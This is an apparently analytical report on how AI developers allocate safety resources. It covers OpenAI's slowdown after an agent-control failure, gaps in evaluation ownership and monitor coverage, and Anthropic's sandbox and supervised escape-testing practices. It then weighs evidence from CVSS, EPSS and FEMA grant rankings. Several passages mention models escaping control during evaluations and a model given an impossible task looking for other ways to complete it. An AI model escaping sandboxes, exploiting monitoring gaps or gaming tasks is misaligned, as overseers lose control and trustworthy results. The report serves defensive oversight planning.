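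Fortune reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own announcement gave the incident as one of two reasons, along with evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Work on customer products continued. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its usual pace, and quotes Glaese as saying that things were very far from normal.

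### Computing power and launch dates

Leike's complaint is the most direct evidence that safety research can lose out when teams compete for processors. The Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy. This is weaker evidence because much long-term research is unrelated to safety. Customers can also lose out. In September 2026, heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

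A company can detect this problem by comparing how long safety jobs and capability jobs of the same size wait for processors. It should also record the requests it refuses, because a team that expects a refusal may stop asking, and its low use of computing power will look like low demand. Such a record could have settled the argument over the superalignment team. The remedy is a minimum amount of computing power for safety that the heads of research cannot reduce without telling the board. OpenAI set a useful precedent in August when it had to move its research into more secure environments and moved safety and alignment work first, so the slowdown did not affect all research equally.

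Shorter release cycles make it harder to fit in testing. If testing takes three weeks and a company cuts its release cycle from twelve weeks to six, testing grows from a quarter of the cycle to half, and the same specialists have to cover twice as many releases. Chen's memo describes this kind of problem. Anthropic warned investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

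The first sign of trouble may be in how staff handle warnings. At Anthropic, a person had to judge each training environment that the automated monitors flagged, and by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than the company could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms. Anthropic does not blame launch dates for this, but a reviewer with a long queue and a deadline has a reason to dismiss doubtful cases. A company should therefore track whether the share of dismissed warnings rises as a launch approaches, and have someone with no stake in the launch recheck a sample. It should also agree on the necessary tests before it sets the launch date, because otherwise it may cut them to fit the time left.

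OpenAI delayed Astra, so launch dates do not always take priority. But Astra was close to the highest tier of OpenAI's framework, and an attack had just been in the news. A cheaper model with an unfinished test is less likely to be delayed.

### Work without an owner

The July incidents at both companies happened during evaluations, where responsibility can easily be unclear. A product team is responsible for what customers use, and a training team is responsible for the training run. But an evaluation may use the training team's model, the security team's sandbox and an outside company's servers, so each group could reasonably assume that another was monitoring it.

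A company can check for gaps in oversight by picking a model that is running somewhere in the company and asking who would receive an alarm about it at three in the morning, and which of its safeguards are off. If nobody can answer within a few minutes, there is a gap. To prevent this, the company can keep a register of every place where a model runs with reduced safeguards, name one owner for each, and refuse access to the model until the entry is complete. Anthropic is building controls that stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than its standard measures.

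Anthropic now also asks outside evaluators of such models to commit to a set of practices. By default, the model runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the evaluator has the model try to escape under close supervision. The evaluator should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it. These checks take little time compared with the weeks of training Anthropic lost after the incidents.

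Shared tools need an owner for a different reason. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's monitoring system worked on the runs it covered, but the company had not extended it to every run that used tools. One person should be responsible for both the tool and its coverage, and should list by name any runs that are not covered. A figure such as 95% coverage would not show whether the other 5% were cyberattack tests with the safeguards off.

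OpenAI's division of preparedness by subject could create a similar gap. The three leaders presumably need some of the same things, such as a version of each model that rarely refuses and a secure place to test it. If each leader expects another to maintain them, the problem may first appear as three slightly different test environments, one of them out of date. Jain could prevent this by assigning each shared item to one leader and including its upkeep in that leader's budget.

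### Departures and the latest incident

OpenAI lost several senior people in a short time. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Commercial leaders left too, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, so the departures do not prove that OpenAI was neglecting safety in particular. They could still seriously affect safety work, because a departing leader may be the only person who remembers why a safeguard exists or which weakness the team had decided to accept temporarily.

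A company should be concerned when interim heads stay for months, or when a decision has to wait because the person who understood it has left. It can reduce the damage from departures by giving every safety lead a deputy with the same access, and by writing down the reason for each safeguard and each accepted risk. Somebody outside the reporting line, perhaps a board member, should also interview those who leave, because a safety lead who resigned over a lack of computing power may not want to say so to the executive who refused it.

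Incidents draw resources towards the danger that has just caused harm. OpenAI's strictest new controls apply to Astra and to cybersecurity work, and a quarter of its production engineers moved to security. That may well have been the best use of those engineers, but Brockman has not said what they stopped doing, so it is impossible to tell whether work on another danger suffered.

Anthropic's experience shows that a well-planned push can have the same effect. Its April effort focused mainly on attackers who might want its models and on its own growing use of agents. The company acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and four months later it was fixing that gap. A company that concentrates on one danger should therefore ask what a different incident would look like and who is still working to prevent it.

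The warning sign is a project on an unrelated danger that falls weeks behind without anyone having decided to delay it. Before moving people, managers should list the work that will stop and have the person responsible for each item agree or object. They should also set a condition for ending the move, as Anthropic did with its criteria for each team. Without one, engineers may drift back to their old work when the news coverage fades, or stay on security after they have fixed the most important problems.

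### Flexible allocation or earlier underinvestment

The transfers could mean that the companies respond well to new risks, that they had spent too little on security beforehand, or both. If models suddenly become much better at attacking computer systems, additional security work becomes more valuable, and a company should move people to it even if its earlier allocation was right. But if the transferred engineers mostly fix problems that were just as dangerous a year earlier, the company should have moved them sooner.

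Anthropic has the stronger case for having allocated resources flexibly. It began moving its engineers nearly four months before it disclosed any incident, explained which changes had raised the risk, and returned most teams to their ordinary work once they had met the criteria. The results also suggest some earlier underinvestment. More than a tenth of its training environments had problems, Anthropic traced some errors to messy code that had built up over time, and it discovered the gap in evaluations late.

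The evidence on OpenAI leans more towards underinvestment. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. A Stratechery interviewer asked him why OpenAI had not acted sooner, given that it had been warning others about such models since February. Brockman replied that a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time, but that weaker models would have found and fixed far fewer flaws.

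Brockman's answer makes sense for flaws that only a very capable model can find. It doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't monitor some runs with tools, or why it had to isolate its research networks more strictly after the incident. Engineers could have done much of the monitoring and isolation work without Astra. Brockman also said that OpenAI had some of its best engineers build a highly secure sandbox early in the year, so the company had anticipated the danger. He did not say whether the July evaluation used that sandbox. If it did not, OpenAI may have needed someone with the authority to make every team use the sandbox more than it needed extra engineering.

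The companies could settle whether the transfers made up for earlier underinvestment or responded to a new risk, using records they probably already have. The most useful would be a list of the flaws that the transferred engineers fixed, showing when somebody first reported each one. Suppose they fixed 100 serious flaws. If 70 of these had been known for more than six months but left alone because nobody had time for them, the company had underinvested. If 70 became dangerous only when a new model could combine them, the transfer was a reasonable response to a change in risk.

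Records of requests for staff and computing power from before the incidents would also help. A refused request for better sandbox monitoring in March would be strong evidence of underinvestment, while no request would suggest that the company had failed to see the risk. Figures for how many security staff each company kept after the transfers ended would be useful too, because a company that needs an emergency transfer every few months probably has too small a permanent team. Anthropic said in August that it was redoubling its security efforts, only a few months after most teams had finished the first round of that work.

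## Checking whether ranking by risk works: evidence from large organisations

A risk ranking can fail in three ways: the scores may not predict where harm will occur, managers may not spend according to the scores, or the spending may not reduce harm. Most studies test only one of these steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a company could rank its four model lines correctly but give its specialists to whichever line launches next, in which case the scores would pass a test of prediction without having made anyone safer.

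### Whether scores predict harm

Software security offers the clearest test of whether risk scores predict attacks, because researchers can count the flaws that attackers exploit. The standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates each published flaw from 0 to 10, and many organisations fix the high-scoring flaws first. To test this rule, *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) compared how often exploited flaws and similar unexploited flaws had high scores.

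Testing whether a score predicts exploitation requires comparing exploited flaws with similar unexploited ones. If 90 of 100 exploited flaws had high scores, but so did 88 of 100 similar unexploited flaws, the score would barely distinguish the two groups. Allodi and Massacci found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A published demonstration of an attack was a better warning sign, and the presence of an attack tool on the black market was better still. CVSS measures how bad a flaw is but, like most capability tiers, leaves out threat, which is how likely anyone is to exploit it.

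The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to fill a gap in CVSS by estimating the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security response teams that runs both systems, uses two measures to judge a rule for choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule would have fixed. Efficiency is the share of the fixed flaws that attackers exploited. Fixing every flaw gives perfect coverage but very poor efficiency.

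FIRST compared two rules on 139,473 flaws published by the start of October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them that month.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule takes less than a twentieth of the work of the CVSS rule and catches about three-quarters as many exploited flaws. However, it misses 1,417 of them, twice as many as the CVSS rule, so an organisation with plenty of engineers might prefer a lower threshold. FIRST was evaluating its own system and could count only the attacks that sensors had detected. It released a newer version in March 2025, so current figures will differ.

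EPSS works because it can learn from thousands of outcomes a month. A company with a mass-market AI model might see that many attempts at ordinary misuse and could train a similar predictor on them. But it would have almost no data for predicting an attack that kills thousands of people.

Counterterrorism is closer to that case, with very high stakes and few events. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the US grants for cities at risk of attack, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits them for Congress. According to GAO's *Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), the grant formula relied largely on population until 2003. In the next two years it added up threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and from 2006 it used threat, vulnerability and consequence.

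FEMA's formula included threat, vulnerability and consequence, but in 2008 GAO found that every state and city had the same vulnerability score, 1.0, so only threat and consequence affected the ranking. FEMA did not measure differences in vulnerability until the 2011 financial year. By 2018 the consequence index made up half of the model. Population, one part of that index, made up 30% of the model, more than threat (25%) or vulnerability (25%).

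Congress also asked for an independent assessment of the department's methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the basic framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence sound. But it judged only the natural disaster models adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether the department's other methods were valid and reliable. It considered the grant programmes reasonably run, given the politics, and recommended that FEMA say openly that it based awards mainly on population density.

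Natural disasters were the exception. The department's models of floods, hurricanes and earthquakes were based on extensive data, and analysts had checked them against real events. The department could therefore produce good risk estimates when it had a record of outcomes and the hazard did not adapt. There is a record of outcomes for ordinary misuse of an AI model but not for catastrophic misuse, and in both cases the people misusing the model adapt.

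The council also advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters into one measure of risk, because the result would probably be inaccurate or misleading. It was more hopeful about comparing possible investments, since one project might reduce several kinds of risk. The example of the four invented model lines uses a single unit for every harm, which is what the council advised against. A company that scores both cyberattacks and biological weapons should probably keep two rankings and combine them only when it compares projects.

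In 2018 GAO found that FEMA had still not tested its whole model, even though small changes had been enough in some years to make one city eligible in place of another. According to GAO, FEMA responded in 2019 by lowering each input, for example by 10%, and recording how much each place's score changed. FEMA also had an outside expert review the model, and GAO then closed its recommendations.

A sensitivity test shows which inputs matter most, but not whether the scores are right. Changing any single factor by 10% would not change the order of the four invented lines, but that is a mild test when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. With the wider ranges used earlier, the flagship came first in only 52% of simulations.

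Missing data can also remove a danger from the ranking. GAO's *Transit Security* (2023) found that FEMA's model for public transport did not include cyber threats, because FEMA had spent about a year looking for suitable data and found no source that covered every eligible transit agency. An AI company that insisted on comparable data for all its model lines could drop a danger in the same way because it has no logs for its open-weight model. A rough estimate with a wide range would be better than leaving the danger out, which treats it as zero.

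### Whether organisations follow the ranking

A ranking has no effect on the part of a budget that other rules control. Between 2008 and 2018, the risk model determined between 51% and 63% of the money in the main grant programme for states, and most of the rest went to minimum grants required by law. In 2012, risk accounted for $56,000 of New Mexico's $2.8 million and $52.9 million of New York's $55.6 million.

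FEMA ranks the 100 largest metropolitan areas and excludes those outside the top 85% of national risk. It groups the remaining cities into funding bands with similar scores, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final choice. With bands, a city can fall several places without losing money for a project that takes two or three years. An AI company could use bands for the same reason. If two model lines have nearly equal scores, moving engineers every time they change places would waste effort on differences the company cannot measure.

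FEMA awards its transit grants by competition, which makes departures from the ranking easier to count. GAO found that in 2021 FEMA rejected 38 of the 93 applications that scored higher than the lowest-scoring winner. FEMA had rejected between 7 and 38 such applications every year since 2015.

Some of these departures made sense. Up to 10 of the 24.7 available points reflected the transit agency's terrorism risk, so a poor project at a high-risk agency could outscore a good one elsewhere. FEMA removed some of these poor projects by hand, which probably moved money to projects with a higher marginal return. But it also added an agency whose application had not scored well enough, because the agency was in a region that FEMA had once classed as high-risk. Officials first said that the Secretary had asked in 2016 for options that spread the money more widely, but they later retracted that explanation.

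FEMA also announced a 20% bonus on the final score for projects that served a national priority, but applied it to only one part of the score. This cut the maximum bonus from 4.94 points to 1.24.

A scoring rule can affect which projects people propose as well as which ones get funded. One transit agency told GAO that it had not applied for money to upgrade its radio system, a high priority for the agency, because it expected a low score. FEMA said it had funded radio projects before. An AI company could similarly miss good projects if staff don't propose them because they expect low scores.

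FEMA's port grants have a similar 20% bonus. GAO's *Port Security* (2025) found that FEMA had never checked whether the bonus led it to fund more priority projects. The bonus has no effect if those projects would have won anyway, or if 20% is too little to lift them over the cut-off. In March 2026 FEMA said it planned to finish assessing the process by September.

Leaders can also override a formula. In 2025 a FEMA memo recommended giving "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, only the legal minimum and moving the rest of their money to other jurisdictions. Courthouse News' *DHS unlawfully favored certain states in counterterrorism grant awards* (2025) reports that the change cost these places $240 million. DHS, FEMA's parent department, also gave more weight to transnational organised crime and less to population density. New York's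 award fell by 79%, according to the attorney general of Illinois, one of the states that sued.

On 22 December 2025, a federal judge ordered the department to return to its earlier allocation. She found that some awards had fallen from millions of dollars to one dollar and that "no plausible, rational formula could produce this result", according to *Decision in State of Illinois v. Noem* (2025), a post on a forum for emergency managers. Axios' *Trump-appointed judge* (2025) reports that the department called the ruling "judicial sabotage" and promised to fight it.

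The states could challenge the awards because the department had published an earlier allocation to compare them with. Inside an AI company, a chief executive could change the scoring weights after seeing which line ranked first, and nobody outside would know. The company should therefore fix the weights before it calculates the scores, and record any later changes.

Specific requirements seem easier to enforce than a general ranking. GAO found that grant projects from 2020 to 2022 generally matched the national priorities, and that grantees met a required level of spending on domestic violent extremism after the department made it a priority. In software security, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and since November 2021 it has required civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline.

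Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security problems, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in the catalogue and 621 days if it was not. Organisations still missed most of the catalogue's deadlines. Some of the difference is probably not due to the catalogue, because organisations would probably hurry to fix a flaw under active attack even without the list. The catalogue also covers only flaws that attackers have already used. An AI company could keep a similar list of working jailbreaks and require every model team to block each one by a set date, but the list would give no warning of a new kind of harm.

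### Whether following the ranking reduces harm

Even a perfectly administered grant may achieve nothing, and FEMA has had trouble finding out whether its preparedness grants work. In 2011 GAO recommended that FEMA measure gaps in the country's preparedness so that it could direct grants towards them. Seven years later, when the department had awarded more than $49 billion in preparedness grants, FEMA expected to need until 2020 to finish. GAO's Chris Currie told Congress that it was too early to tell how the results would affect the grants (Currie (2018), in *National Preparedness*). An association of the funded urban areas published a report claiming that the city grants were effective, but The Daily Signal criticised the report's methods and pointed out that it was not independent.

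Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, asked whether the extra security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was worth its cost. They put the increase at more than $1 trillion over ten years, including indirect costs such as airport delays. Nobody could measure how many attacks the spending had prevented, so they calculated the number needed to justify its cost, which was 1,667 a year if each attack would have done $100 million of damage, or 167 if each would have done $1 billion. They concluded that the spending had been excessive, even on assumptions that favoured it.

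Their calculation covers the total, not how it is divided among cities, but they also criticise how the department ranked targets. A common method gave each target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added them. A target with 70 points for vulnerability and consequences and none for likelihood would score 70 and rank above one with 40 and the maximum 20, which would score 60, even though the first had no chance of being attacked. Adding points is correct only when each extra point multiplies risk by a fixed amount, as with the tenfold levels in the earlier rating example.

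Mueller and Stewart also object to relative rankings. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and that does not justify spending heavily on tsunami defences. Similarly, the invented company cannot work out whether to spend 10 units on safety or 100 just from knowing that the flagship accounts for 38% of its total risk.

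An AI company could easily adopt the break-even method for ordinary misuse. In the malicious-software example, two attempts a month succeed and each does $50,000 of damage. A safeguard that costs $10,000 a month has to prevent one success every five months to pay for itself, and the company could check this against its own records. For a catastrophe, the method can only show how large a reduction in probability the company would have to believe in to justify the safeguard's cost.

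Tengs and Graham (1996) provide the best-known estimate of what better allocation could achieve. *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* examined 185 ways of saving lives in the United States, from medical treatments to pollution controls. The country spent about $21.4 billion a year on them and prevented about 56,700 early deaths. If it had spent the same money where each dollar saved the most lives, it could have prevented about 60,200 more, roughly doubling the total.

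This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that the published estimates of costs and effects are correct and that money can move freely between very different programmes. In practice, a factory that saves money on pollution controls doesn't give it to a hospital. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling also pointed out in *Five Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that most of the environmental measures in the study had never taken effect, so cancelling them would have freed no money. Other critics note that a count of lives saved ignores illness, damage to nature, and whether people chose to take the risk.

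An AI company can move its engineers much more easily than a country can move money from factories to hospitals, so the first problem matters less. Poor estimates matter more, because AI companies lack the decades of data about deaths that public health researchers could draw on. Tengs and Graham ranked measures by lives saved per dollar, which is a marginal return, so their result doesn't support ranking by the size of a risk. The doubling is probably a more realistic guide to the possible gain than the earlier invented budget, in which the better package removed almost five times as much risk.

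Research on companies comes closer to observing what happens after adoption. Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks together instead of leaving each department to handle its own. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011) found that US insurers that used it had a market value about 20% higher than other insurers. *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2011) used ratings of insurers' risk management and found that value rose with the rating at the lower levels, but did not rise further when a company moved from good traditional methods to enterprise risk management.

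Better-run firms may simply be more likely to adopt enterprise risk management. Suppose 50 well-run firms are worth 120 each and 50 badly run firms are worth 100 each. If 40 of the well-run firms and 10 of the badly run ones adopt the system, and it has no effect, the adopters are still worth 116 on average and the other firms 104. In a simple comparison, the system would appear to raise a firm's value by almost 12%. Researchers can adjust for size, debt and other things they can measure, as Hoyt and Liebenberg did, but good management is hard to measure.

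*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored US banks on how strong and independent their risk managers were. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. Because the scores were measured before the crisis, they cannot reflect controls that banks strengthened in response to it. But a cautious board might both appoint powerful risk managers and avoid risky loans, so the risk managers may not have caused the difference. The study also tested the authority of risk managers, not whether banks ranked their risks correctly. This makes it better evidence for giving a safety office the power to object than for any scoring formula.

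### Measures a company could use

None of these studies took place in an AI company, and outsiders have no published risk scores to compare with incidents. A developer could run the tests itself, though, and the easiest is to write down forecasts and check them against what happens.

For each line, the company could forecast the probability of a particular kind of incident in the next quarter, then grade the forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the incident happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the incident happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The risk model should also score better than a simple forecast, such as one based only on each line's number of users or its incidents in the previous quarter. If it does not, the company could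 use the simple forecast instead and save the experts' time.

How long such a test takes depends on the line. The company expects 30 successful attempts a year on C, the open-weight model. If the true figure were 60, a year of good incident reports would almost certainly reveal the error. On A, the flagship, a year with no successes would be little evidence that the estimate is right, because doubling the expected 0.4 successes a year would only lower the chance of such a year from 67% to 45%.

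For A, the company would have to test parts of the score separately. It could predict how often specialists would get past the safeguards, then have them try. With a vulnerability of 0.02, 500 realistic attempts should produce about 10 successes. If they produced 25, the company would have good reason to raise its estimate without waiting for a real attack. These tests would not measure how many real attackers there are or how much harm they would do, so the threat and impact estimates for A would remain largely untested.

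Two biases can distort the comparison between forecasts and incidents. First, a line with a high score gets more monitoring, which finds more incidents and makes the score look accurate. The company can reduce this bias by examining the same number of randomly chosen conversations on every line it can monitor. Second, the company may respond to a high score by adding effective safeguards, which prevent the incidents and make the forecast look like a false alarm. Each forecast should therefore state which safeguards it assumes. It should also name the model version, because it may not apply to a replacement released a few weeks later.

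The company could test whether the ranking reduces harm by introducing it on different lines at different times, in random order. Suppose incidents fall from 40 to 28 a quarter on the lines that start first, and from 40 to 36 on the lines still waiting. The ranking would account for a reduction of about 8, not 12, because something else seems to have reduced incidents by 4.

This test is weak with only four lines, because they can be ordered in just 24 ways and even the most favourable result would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The lines also affect one another. If the ranking moves specialists from a waiting line to one that has started, or drives attackers from the started line to the waiting one, incidents on the waiting line will rise and the ranking will look better than it is. The company should track total harm across all lines as well as the difference between them.

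Choosing by lot among projects with nearly equal scores would give the company more cases to compare. Suppose six projects have similar estimated returns and the budget covers three. A random draw would sacrifice little expected safety, because the company has no good reason to prefer any of them. Over several rounds, it could compare outcomes where it funded a project with outcomes where it did not. This would test whether projects achieve what their sponsors promise, which the company assumes when it scores them. A lottery would be wrong where the company has strong evidence that one project prevents much more harm.

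An audit can establish whether spending followed the ranking, even if the company has had no incidents. The auditor compares the ranked project list with the hours and computing power each project received, and counts the projects passed over for lower-ranked ones, as GAO did with the transit grants. In the earlier budget, a manager who funded the projects for A and C would have passed over three projects with better returns.

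Managers can be right to depart from the list. The robust package, for example, left out the B project because that project might have driven attackers to C. Managers should therefore write down the reason for each departure when they make it, and the auditor should later check whether it was correct. If attempts on C did not rise when the company tightened B's safeguards for some other purpose, the reason for leaving out the B project would look much weaker. If the managers' choices usually turn out better than the rankings they overruled, the company should change the formula.

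The auditor should not work for the office that produces the ranking. The auditor should ask the model teams which projects they decided not to propose. Most companies would do best to start with the audit, because it can be finished within one budget cycle. It also makes the other tests easier to interpret, since a company that never followed its ranking cannot learn from its incidents whether following it would have helped.
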